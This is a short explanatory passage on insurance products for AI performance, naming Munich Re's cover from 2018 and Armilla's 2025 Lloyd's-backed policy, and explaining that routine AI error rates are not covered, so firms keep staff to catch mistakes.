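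Some insurers also sell cover specifically for AI. The German company Munich Re began insuring the performance of AI systems in 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for businesses that face claims because an AI tool performed worse than expected. This kind of policy would not normally pay for mistakes that an AI system makes at its usual rate, because those are expected. Unless a firm's professional indemnity insurance covers them, the firm has to pay for them itself, so it at least still has a reason to employ people to catch them.
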